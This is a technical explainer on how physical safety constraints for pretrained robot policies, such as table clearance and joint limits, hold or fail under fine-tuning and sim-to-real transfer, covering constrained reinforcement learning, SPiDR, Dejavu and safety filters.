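# Preserving physical safety constraints when pretrained robot policies are adapted to new tasks

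## How pretrained robot policies are adapted, and what a physical safety constraint is

A pretrained robot policy is a neural network that turns a robot's observations into actions and has already been trained, in simulation or on many recorded demonstrations. Users usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on data from their own task, robot or workplace. This extra training can change the robot's behavior in unintended ways. For example, an arm that used to stay clear of the table may start to hit it. A physical safety constraint is a limit on what a robot may do to people, objects or itself, such as a minimum distance, a joint limit or a ban on falls. Researchers study which of these constraints still hold after a policy changes, and what engineers can do about those that don't.

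### Policies that see, read and act

Researchers call the large, general-purpose policies robot foundation models. Many of them are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the red block" and output robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write the policy as a probability distribution

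$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ the observations so far (images, and in many systems the robot's joint positions), $l$ the instruction, and $\theta$ the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most VLAs the action is seven numbers, according to Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. Three set the position of the gripper, three its orientation, and one how far it opens.

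A VLA usually predicts a sequence of future actions from one observation of the scene. π0, a widely used open model, predicts up to 50 at a time. The robot carries out this "action chunk" before the policy processes a new image. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning one of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models for humanoid robots, uses 1.6-second chunks. If a hand enters the workspace just after a chunk begins, the policy cannot respond until the chunk ends.

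Other software sits between the policy and the motors. Valle and colleagues describe a motion controller that keeps commands within the robot's velocity limits and joint ranges. In *CLIFT*, the VLA gives only coarse targets for the arms, hands and walking direction, and a separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps the humanoid balanced. Fine-tuning the VLA doesn't change the controller, so a joint limit that the controller enforces should still hold. Clearance from a table may not, if only the VLA keeps the gripper away from it. Balance is only partly protected, because a fine-tuned VLA may send the controller targets unlike those it was trained on.

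A current example is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. In a proof-of-concept project with the robot maker Apptronik and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, the company put Apollo 2 humanoids on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers, with a success rate of 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A second model kept track of the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

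It is also a case of adaptation. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of post-training (further training after the general pretraining) had improved performance markedly, and that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. His remark appears in a Chinese news report, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (roughly, "Google launches its most powerful robot model"; 宋, 2026). According to the report, the developers have not disclosed the duration of the task or the number of trials, so 96% could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. The figure also doesn't show what happened in the other 4%, since a dropped bracket and a blow to a bystander would each count as one failure.

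Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on other bodies. Apollo 2 has five-fingered hands with 22 degrees of freedom, while the Franka Duo, a second platform that Gasgoo lists, has a two-finger gripper. A policy's embodiment is the body it controls, including its joints, sensors, size and strength. Changing the embodiment can break a constraint even if the policy issues the same commands. For example, a policy might have learned to stop the wrist 15 cm above the table, using a gripper that reaches 12 cm below the wrist. With a hand that reaches 17 cm, the same wrist position would drive the fingers into the tabletop.

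Adapting a policy to a new robot body no longer takes much data. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, Google DeepMind's product page for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, lists a requirement of fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. By comparison, Open X-Embodiment, one of the main public pretraining collections, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 embodiments, by Li and colleagues' count. When fine-tuning takes so little data and time, people will do it often, and each time the existing evidence that the robot behaves safely will be about the policy as it was before fine-tuning.

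### Adapting by imitation and adapting by reward

Behavior cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, which a human operator often produces by steering the robot remotely. Training adjusts the weights so as to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big]$$

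over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations $\tau$, each with its instruction $l$. The formula contains no term for collisions. Whatever the policy learns about safety it has to pick up from what the demonstrators happened to do.

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* that training a policy to imitate safe demonstrations does not generally make it safe, though it may be enough for simple pick-and-place tasks. More data brings the policy closer to the demonstrators' behavior but cannot guarantee that it will never produce a dangerous action. Even a rough approximation may require an unreasonable amount of data once the robot faces unfamiliar objects and disturbances. Some of that data should not be collected at all, such as recordings of people walking into the reach of a heavy industrial arm.

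The loss is another reason for doubt. Suppose the gripper passes 2 cm above the table in a demonstration, and the policy is trained with squared error, a common special case of the formula above. A prediction 3 cm too high gives the same loss as one 3 cm too low, though the low one puts the gripper into the table. Errors also build up over a long motion, because a small deviation moves the robot to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

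Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it toward actions that bring more reward over the whole attempt. With this method, collisions can enter the training signal because the policy actually has them during training and the designer can penalize them. If the designer forgets the penalty, training will favor risky shortcuts. For example, if only fast picking is rewarded, a path that skims the tabletop earns more than one that keeps a comfortable margin.

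The trials themselves are also hazardous. Li and colleagues point out that rewards from physical trials are expensive to collect, and that unsafe exploration by a robot has consequences that unsafe text generation does not. Developers therefore have good reason to do this training in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage, but the training then depends on the simulator's physics.

### A constraint as a function

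Engineers can write many physical safety constraints as a function $g(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that must stay at or below zero:

$$g(x) \le 0.$$

For the table, let $z$ be the height of the gripper's lowest point, $z_{\text{table}}$ the height of the tabletop and $m$ a safety margin. Then

$$g(x) = z_{\text{table}} + m - z.$$

With the tabletop at 40 cm and a margin of 1 cm, a gripper at 45 cm gives $g = -4$ cm, so the constraint holds with 4 cm to spare. At 40.5 cm, $g = +0.5$ cm, so the robot has violated the constraint even though it has not touched anything.

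The same form covers a joint limit ($g = q - q_{\max}$ for a joint angle $q$ and its maximum) and an obstacle ($g = d_{\min} - d$ for the current distance $d$ and the minimum permitted distance). For collisions between parts of the robot itself, Tölle and colleagues enclose the critical parts in simple volumes such as spheres. A robot must typically satisfy many constraints at once.

To use this notation, someone has to know the constraint and write it down. Tölle and colleagues also require $g$ to be continuously differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the robot moves. These requirements are easy to meet for a fixed table but harder for an obstacle that the robot must first find with a camera. A rule like "do not squeeze a ripe strawberry too hard" needs a force threshold that may differ from one strawberry to the next.

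For reinforcement learning, the constraint has to be expressed as a cost $c$ that the robot incurs at each time step. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two common choices. The cost can be an indicator, which is 1 whenever the robot is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, or it can vary continuously with the distance to the constraint boundary. These can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, so a cost figure means little unless one knows which kind it is. For example, a gripper that sinks 1 mm past the limit for ten steps scores 10 on the indicator, and one that sinks 50 mm past it for a single step scores 1. If the cost is instead the depth of the violation in millimeters, summed over the steps, the scores are 10 and 50.

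### A budget for the average, or a limit at every step

The usual framework for learning under such costs is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r$, a cost $c$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a budget $\beta$. The learning problem is

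$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\beta .$$

Under this formulation, the policy should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations. They say it is popular because it is convenient, since cost has the same mathematical form as reward and an algorithm can combine the two in one weighted sum.

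The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007, even though it can injure someone as badly as a collision at the start. With $\gamma = 1$ and an indicator cost, the sum is called the cumulative cost and equals the number of violations in one episode, or attempt at the task.

The constraint is much weaker because it limits only the expected number of collisions, which is an average over episodes. Suppose a robot touches nothing in 99 of 100 episodes and collides 50 times in the other. The average is $50/100 = 0.5$ collisions per episode, so the policy passes with a budget of 1. A policy that brushes the table exactly once in every episode also passes, but it scores worse on this measure because it averages 1 collision per episode.

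A stricter formulation in the same survey demands that the limit hold at every step, with certainty:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big]=1\quad\text{for every } t .$$

With an indicator cost and the threshold $\xi$ at zero, the robot may never violate the constraint, so both policies fail. Other formulations lie between these. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. The policy with the one disastrous episode violates the constraint in about 1% of episodes and would pass a limit of 5%, while the policy that always brushes the table does so in 100% and would fail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that the expected cost can also be replaced with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. For the policy with the disastrous episode, the average over the worst 5% of the 100 episodes is $50/5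 = 10$ collisions, ten times the budget.

The right version of the constraint depends on the harm. Heat in a motor accumulates, so a budget over time describes it well. An average over episodes is not a suitable measure for a blow to a person's head.

*FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, shows how to turn the per-step limit into a budget by using an indicator cost (1 for each step that violates the limit, 0 otherwise), no discounting and episodes of finite length. A budget of zero is then equivalent to the per-step limit, because the number of violations is never negative and can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. But testing cannot confirm that the average is zero. A policy that violates the constraint in 3% of its episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation. Experiments can show that violations are rare, but a claim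 that they are impossible needs a mathematical argument about the robot and its controller.

Limits also differ in when they apply. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of methods for per-step limits, distinguishes safety after training has converged from safety during training. A simulated robot can crash while it learns a safe policy, but a robot that learns on the factory floor is already operating during training, so the limit has to hold then too.

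### Lost, never learned, or true only in the simulator

When an adapted robot hits the table, at least three different things may have gone wrong.

The policy may have satisfied the constraint before fine-tuning and then lost that behavior. Fine-tuning changes weights that earlier behavior depended on, and the behavior can disappear if the new data doesn't reinforce it. The general effect, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new, is called catastrophic forgetting.

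A policy may also violate a constraint because it never learned it. A VLA that has only handled fruit on an empty table has had no chance to learn to steer around a row of bottles. If it knocks them over after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning did not remove that ability.

The constraint may also have held only in the simulator, where the motors respond instantly and the table is exactly where the model puts it. A real arm can brake a little late and travel a centimeter too far. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real robot respond to the same action, and it can cause collisions even when the policy's weights have not changed.

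A single test of the finished robot cannot distinguish these failures. A study has to count violations before and after adaptation, under the same conditions, and if it uses a simulator, it also has to count them on the real robot. The invented figures below show the pattern each failure would produce, as the number of episodes out of 100 with a violation.

| What went wrong | Original policy, simulator | Original policy, robot | Adapted policy, simulator | Adapted policy, robot |
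|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint lost in adaptation | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Constraint never learned | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Constraint held only in simulation | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The last column is 20 in every case, so a reader can't tell the cases apart from that column alone. Real cases can be mixtures, and then the sizes of the differences matter more than the pattern.

Testing under the same conditions requires the same objects, starting positions and settings for running the policy. The settings matter because a longer action chunk alone can cause a collision. *CLIFT* runs every variant with the same chunk length, replanning and guidance settings, so that differences in performance come from training alone. It compares task performance, but a study of safety needs the same controls.

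The original policy can also be a misleading baseline. It may be unable to do the new task, and a robot that only hovers above the table never hits it. If the adapted policy does hit the table, it would then seem to have forgotten the constraint. A fair test therefore includes a task the original policy could already do, under the same constraint, and reports both successes and violations.

Developers of VLAs typically report success rates, which don't show whether a robot completed a task safely. Valle and colleagues looked at runs that an existing benchmark had labeled successful and found robots that collided with objects or dropped things repeatedly before finishing. The benchmark checks only the final state of the scene, for instance whether the object has reached its target, and not how the robot got there. Human experts then graded 908 successful runs by three VLAs and found striking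 differences in quality between them. The 96% from the Mercedes-Benz lines and the small drop in performance there have the same limitation, since a robot could regularly touch things it shouldn't and still deliver the bracket.

Engineers have three main ways to keep an adapted policy within safety constraints. Constrained reinforcement learning fine-tunes the policy under a limit on safety violations, often using a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on those violations. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes or replaces unsafe actions, regardless of which policy proposed them. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning restricts how much of the network the new data can alter. Its best-known form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. Li and colleagues describe LoRA as the standard way to adapt VLAs. Freezing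 weights can at best preserve what the policy learned in pretraining, so it does not by itself help with a constraint the policy never learned.

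## Constraints that hold in simulation and fail on the robot

Two studies measure how well constraints hold across the sim-to-real gap, one on a remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, the other on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). In both, the researchers train the policy in one simulator and run it elsewhere without fine-tuning, so forgetting cannot explain any new violations.

Motors are a common cause of these failures. *Into My Arms* (2026), a paper on the care robot AIREC, describes a simulator that computed joint torques from an ideal formula, while the real robot had a controller whose exact equation the developers did not know. The real joints followed their commands with only a small lag, but their torques differed substantially from the simulated ones. In such a case, a limit on joint angles may still hold on the real robot while a limit on torque fails.

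### Why varying the simulator is not enough

Engineers usually deal with the sim-to-real gap through domain randomization. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different friction, masses or motor strength, so that the real robot is less likely to behave in a way that training didn't cover. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, dates the visual version of the idea to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, researchers studying four-legged robots found that randomizing the dynamics was not enough. They first had to build a better model of the motors and then randomize only what remained uncertain.

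Domain randomization can work very well. In *CopyQuad* (2026), a real ANYmal-D quadruped survived its episodes at least as often as the simulated one in all five behaviors. Some simulated episodes had a slippery floor or a weak motor, neither of which the real robot faced.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, examined whether domain randomization also preserves safety constraints. Training then maximizes the average reward subject to

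$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d,$$

where $\xi$ is one set of physical parameters, $\mu$ the distribution from which the engineers draw it, $\hat p_\xi$ the simulator with those parameters, $C$ the expected discounted cost and $d$ the budget. This is the budget constraint of a CMDP, averaged over simulators.

A policy can keep its average safety cost across simulators within budget and still exceed the budget in one of them. Suppose a policy's costs in three equally likely simulators are 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4, which is within a budget of 5. If the real floor is as slippery as the one in the third simulator, the real cost will be about 9.

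The real robot can also differ from all of the simulators in the same direction. A proof by As and colleagues shows that this can defeat domain randomization even when the error is small, using an example with a single decision. The robot chooses a bold or a cautious action and then stays permanently in one of two places. In the first place it receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and in the second it receives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a simulator error of 0.1, suppose every simulator gives the bold action a 60% chance of leading to the first place and the cautious action 50%, while the real chances are 70% and 60%.

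Staying in the first location forever has a discounted cost of 9, so the bold action costs $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$ in simulation. This meets a budget of 5.4, so training selects the bold action for its higher reward. In reality, the bold action costs $0.7 \times 9 = 6.3$, which exceeds the budget, while the cautious action would have cost 5.4 and stayed within it. Giving some simulators more weight than others does not help here, because they all contain the same error.

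Training across a wider range of simulators does not always help either. In one study, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with its throttle parameter varied between 0.4 and 0.6, then over wider ranges, the widest being 0.1 to 0.9. When they tested the policies in a more realistic simulator, the cost exceeded the budget every time.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

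As and colleagues derive an upper bound for the real cost, which they call Lemma 4.1. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulator and reality:

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D .$$

$p^\star$ is the real dynamics and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\bar D$ is the average mismatch between the simulated and real dynamics, measured at each state and action by the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. If both dynamics are deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states. The average is over the simulators and the states and actions that the policy reaches in them, with later steps weighted less.

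The Lipschitz constant $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. It is large where a small displacement can turn a clean pass into a collision.

Suppose the simulated cost is 4, the budget 5, the discount factor 0.9, the Lipschitz constant 2 and the mean mismatch 0.1. Then

$$4+\frac{0.9\times 2}{1-0.9}\times 0.1 = 4+1.8 = 5.8 .$$

The policy stays well within its budget in simulation, but the bound on its real cost exceeds 5, so safety on the robot is not assured. The real cost may still be 4 or less. To guarantee a real cost of at most 5, the mean mismatch would have to be below about 0.056. The bound also depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.99, with the other numbers unchanged, the same mismatch adds 19.8 to the bound instead of 1.8.

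The bound is exact in the example with the bold and the cautious action, so no tighter formula holds without further assumptions. The simulators are wrong only at the first step, which carries a tenth of the discounted weight, so the mean mismatch is 0.01. The Lipschitz constant is 10, because the two places are one unit apart and their future costs differ by 10. The extra term is then 0.9, and $5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3$, which is the real cost.

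The mean is over the states a policy reaches, so two policies from the same simulator can have very different gaps. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies on a Unitree Go2, a small quadruped, one trained to save energy and the other trained without that objective. The policy without the energy objective reached more difficult terrain in simulation, but on the real robot's obstacle courses it violated operating limits substantially more and was less reliable. Adding a 20-millisecond control delay in simulation raised its velocity error from 0.17 to 0.47, while the energy-saving policy's error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

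The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning in a simulator, as in SafeVLA, which also includes a demonstration on a real robot. If fine-tuning makes a policy faster, for example, the policy may enter states that the simulator models badly. Its real cost can then rise while its simulated cost stays the same, and a real-world test of the original policy would not reveal this.

### Adding the uncertainty to the cost

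SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". The idea is to make the policy pay for entering states where the simulator may be wrong. The ideal surcharge would be proportional to the true mismatch, which is unknown. As and colleagues use the disagreement among simulators instead. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action, and one simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost $c$.
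2. A further $n$ versions of the simulator compute the next state from the same starting state and action.
3. The algorithm takes the variance of these $n$ predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, and adds the variances up. The sum is the disagreement $v(s,a)$.
4. It replaces the cost with $\tilde c = c + \lambda\, v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight, and continues from the next state of the first simulator.

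A standard CMDP algorithm then trains the policy to keep the total of $\tilde c$ within the original budget. CRPO, which As and colleagues often use, updates the policy to lower the cost when the estimated cost is over budget, and to raise the reward otherwise.

Suppose a car takes a fast corner and four simulators predict speeds of 1.9, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.1 m/s, while agreeing on everything else. The variance is 0.01. With $\lambda = 45$, one of the weights that As and colleagues used on their real car, this step adds a penalty of 0.45. On a slow straight, where the predictions coincide, the penalty is zero.

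A simpler approach is to lower the budget in simulation and leave the cost unchanged. As and colleagues tried budgets of 7.5 and 0 for the real car, but the car still exceeded its limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the constraint. A lower budget also penalizes every state alike, including those the simulator models well.

SPiDR can make a policy too cautious, because the policy may avoid states that are safe on the robot but uncertain in simulation. It adds little computation. In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight simulators were enough to satisfy the safety constraint, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

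### The car and the quadruped

The car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The penalty for driving into an obstacle equaled the car's kinetic energy at that moment, and the penalty for each step outside the arena was 1. As and colleagues trained policies from five random seeds and ran each policy five times on the real car, using a motion-capture system to measure its position.

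The quadruped, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk forward, walk sideways or turn. Each step was assigned a cost of 1 if any joint was beyond 75% of its maximum or minimum angle. For a joint with limits at ±40°, the threshold would be ±30°. Exceeding the threshold does no damage by itself, but As and colleagues note that excessive joint motion can make the legs collide and the robot fall. Each policy had ten trials, and all policies received the same sequences of commands.

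On both robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it in reality, "dramatically" according to As and colleagues. SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget. The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the quadruped experiment with PPO, a different learning algorithm.

The added caution reduced performance only slightly. On the car it improved performance, because the policies from domain randomization often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower ones did not. On the quadruped, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from the simulator to the robot.

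As and colleagues also ran RAMU, an earlier algorithm for safe learning under uncertain dynamics, on the quadruped. It followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of the trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. The comparison is less informative than these results suggest because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues suspect that the lack of domain randomization explains the falls.

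The same contrast appeared when a second simulator replaced the real robot. SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, while domain randomization met it in none. In five of the tasks, the test simulator varied a physical property that had been fixed in training, such as the length of a pole. In the sixth, the race car was trained on a simplified model without tire forces and tested on one that included them, and SPiDR was the only method to pass.

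All of these results concern average cost. A robot within its budget may still have had a bad trial.

### What the guarantee depends on

As and colleagues prove that a policy within the penalized budget is also within the real one. The proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch requires. No one can check this in simulation, because the mismatch is a distance from the real robot's behavior. They therefore add a second result, which relates the mismatch to the disagreement $v$. With high probability,

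$$M \le k_1 v + k_2\varepsilon + r_n,$$

where $M$ is the mismatch of the worst simulator at a given state and action, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The remainder $r_n$ shrinks toward zero as the number $n$ of simulators grows. The term with $\varepsilon$ does not, since $\varepsilon$ is an assumed limit on how far the real dynamics are from the average simulator. An engineer needs real data to know whether the assumption is true.

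The penalty can fail when every simulator leaves out the same effect. If none of them includes the play in a worn gear, for example, they may all predict the same wrong next state. Their disagreement is then zero, and so is the penalty, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the predictions always spread by some minimum amount. As and colleagues call this assumption mild because many real systems are noisy, but the simulators' predictions can have zero spread even if the robot is noisy.

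*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) deals with missing effects more directly. It disturbs the joint torques during training in ways that depend on the robot's state and do not correspond to any one physical parameter. The tests include spring-like joint stiffness that was absent from training.

In practice, SPiDR's weight $\lambda$ also depends on real data. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, trying the largest candidate on the robot, and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first run is already safe if the initial value is large enough, but engineers have to judge what is large enough from what they know of the simulator. As and colleagues followed this procedure themselves, so their real trials served partly to tune the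 method.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, independently tested SPiDR on three benchmarks that used a second simulator in place of reality. SPiDR stayed safe in all three, but they had tuned its penalty weight $\lambda$ for each benchmark on runs in that second simulator, arriving at 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The recommended starting value for the third benchmark was 120, and with a penalty that heavy, no policy could meet the constraint. An engineer therefore can't ensure safety just by choosing a very large weight.

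Tangri and Calliess also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy about to be installed. They propose a test for that policy, called Dejavu, which needs recordings of a safe policy already operating on the real system. The test reweights the recorded costs by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, compared with the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded sequence of actions, the cost that follows counts double. The test then computes an upper confidence limit for the new policy's real cost, and the new policy replaces the old one only if that limit is within the budget.

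An inaccurate simulator can then delay an update but does not affect the guarantee. The experiments allowed at most a 10% probability of ever installing an unsafe policy, over any number of updates.

Dejavu needs a lot of data. Two of the benchmarks allowed 10 million real steps, which would be about 56 hours of operation at 50 actions per second. The guarantee also assumes that the weights never exceed a cap. In one benchmark the cap removed about 20% of the total weight on average, which makes the estimated cost too low. Tangri and Calliess observed no breach of the safety requirement, but the proof did not strictly cover that run.

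Another option is to keep learning on the robot with a cautious policy as a backup. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that switches to the cautious policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come reaches the budget. The cautious policy can come from a simulator, but the proof assumes that it is safe on the real robot, so the problem that SPiDR addresses remains.

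### A quadrotor in two simulators and in flight

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, report by how many millimeters their policy violates a constraint when the simulator changes. The policy flies to a target at up to 1 m/s between vertical cylinders 1.4 m across. It receives the cylinders' exact positions, so perception errors don't affect the results.

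The training constraint is based on the most dangerous moments of a flight rather than its cumulative cost. Each time step gets a score that rises as the drone approaches a cylinder, and a smooth version of the maximum combines these scores. Tan and colleagues tested how well each measure separates flights with a collision from flights without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smooth maximum reached 0.998, and the cumulative cost reached 0.697.

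They then ran the policy, without further training, in Gazebo, a second simulator with more detailed physics. There, the flight-control software PX4 carried out the policy's commands. Finally, they repeated a tenth of the test cases on a real quadrotor.

| | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 100 | 100 | 10% of the cases |
| Mean deepest incursion into an obstacle | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |
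| Safety score (lower is safer) | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Velocity-tracking cost | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |

The deepest incursion in Gazebo was 97.1 mm. Tan and colleagues think the likely causes are noise and a different response from the low-level controller. The velocity-tracking cost rose by only 13%, so an engineer looking only at task performance would have noticed little.

The real flights had no incursions, but there were few. If one flight in five had an incursion on average, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing none in ten flights. The safety score was nearly as high as in Gazebo, which suggests that the drone flew almost as close to the obstacles. On a second real course, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m, the drone reached all 12 targets but entered an obstacle by up to 8 cm on one of the 12 legs.

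The policy had not fully learned the constraint for the test flights even before the transfer. The training target for the safety score was 0.35, which corresponds to a clearance of about 26 cm by the study's formula, but the policy scored 0.669 on these flights in the simulator it had trained in. Changing simulators then made its safety performance worse.

"No incursions" is also a weaker result than it seems. Tan and colleagues measure clearance from the drone's center of mass, so a rotor could strike a cylinder without it counting as an incursion. In the real flights, the cylinders existed only in the policy's input, and physical objects marked their approximate positions.

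Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training by a margin that covers the gap. A 10 cm margin would have covered the worst flight in Gazebo, but it would have taken up 20 cm of a 1.01 m corridor. Gazebo is also a simulator, and about ten real flights are too few to show how large the margin should be for the real drone.

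## Octo and π0 fine-tuned on safe demonstrations, with and without a safety filter

Tölle and colleagues tested whether safe demonstrations are enough to make a robot safe. They fine-tuned two pretrained policies, π0 and Octo, by behavior cloning on recordings that contained only safe motions. Both policies still violated their constraints. Putting a safety filter called ATACOM between each policy and the motors stopped the violations without further training of either policy.

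### The two robots and their constraints

π0 controlled a Franka Research 3, an arm working at a table. Its instruction was to grab a named object, such as a strawberry or a tennis ball, and put it into a box. An operator with a virtual-reality controller steered the arm through about 300 demonstrations. The researchers varied the positions of the objects and the box, and added or removed cans, bottles and other distractions. They then fine-tuned all of π0's weights for 10,000 steps.

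The tests had three levels of difficulty. In the easy task, the arm picked up a plastic fruit, and the main hazard was the tabletop. In the medium task, a tennis ball lay about 10 cm from a large cardboard box. In the hard task, up to three obstacles stood in the workspace.

Octo, an open-source policy, controlled a Kuka LBR iiwa 14 arm that played air hockey. The arm had to hit a puck into the goal with a mallet, subject to 14 constraints. Two keep the mallet at the height of the table surface, three concern the table's edges, two set minimum heights for the wrist and elbow, and seven are joint limits. Octo trained for 50,000 steps on 500 demonstrations from a planning program.

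### Violations after fine-tuning

Without the filter, π0 frequently hit the table in the fruit task. A plot of the gripper's vertical speed in one run shows π0 correcting its height only after the impact. In the other two tasks, the arm often knocked over obstacles but still put the right object in the box. Tölle and colleagues don't state how many runs they made per task.

The air hockey results appear in two papers. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, March 2025) is the shorter one, and a longer paper with the π0 experiments followed in May. Both compare Octo with and without the filter at several stages of fine-tuning, but they differ on important points.

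| | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting of the fine-tuning | Simulation and real robot | Simulation |
| Setting of the comparison | "The physical system" | Simulation, 500 episodes per stage |
| Violations without the filter | Increase with training | Persist |
| Success rate without the filter | Lower than with it | Similar to that with it |
| Marks on the success axis | 25% and 50% | 45% and 55% |
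| Marks on the violation axis | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |

The May version is the better evidence because it gives the number of episodes and describes the test procedure. It also casts doubt on the March version, whose comparison would have required running Octo on the real table without the filter. In an appendix to the May version, Tölle and colleagues explain that this was too unsafe because Octo might hit the table hard. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so testing the claim that violations increase with training requires a new experiment.

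An increase in violations during fine-tuning would not prove forgetting. Early in fine-tuning, a policy may move hesitantly and miss the puck. As it learns to strike harder, it has more opportunities to leave the permitted area, even if it was never able to stay inside.

The size of the violations is also hard to interpret. The plots show the largest violation of any constraint, and the constraints have different units. For a joint, the researchers use

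$$g = \frac{(q-\bar q)^2}{\Delta q^2}-1,$$

where $\bar q$ is the middle of the joint's range and $\Delta q$ is half its width. A value of 0.5 then means that the joint is 22% farther from the middle than its limit allows. For the mallet's position, 0.5 would mean half a meter if the unit is the meter. The plots therefore show that unfiltered Octo broke its constraints by a large amount, but not how hard it would have hit anything.

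### Why safe demonstrations did not teach the constraints

Tölle and colleagues argue that a policy would need unsafe demonstrations as well as safe ones to learn the difference. Suppose that in every recording the gripper stops 1 cm above the table. The recordings fit both the rule "never go lower than 1 cm" and the rule "go down until the strawberry is between the fingers". The two rules produce the same motion until the policy misjudges the strawberry's position or has to pick a smaller strawberry, and no recording shows what happens when the gripper goes too low.

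The way π0's training actions were obtained may have added to the violations. The operator controlled the velocity of the Franka's gripper, but π0 had to output joint velocities, so the researchers trained it on the joint velocities the robot had measured, not on commands. A joint lags slightly behind its command, so a policy that sends measured velocities as commands may brake a little late. Tölle and colleagues expected only slight differences and found that the policy worked well, but they report no test of whether the lag contributed to the collisions.

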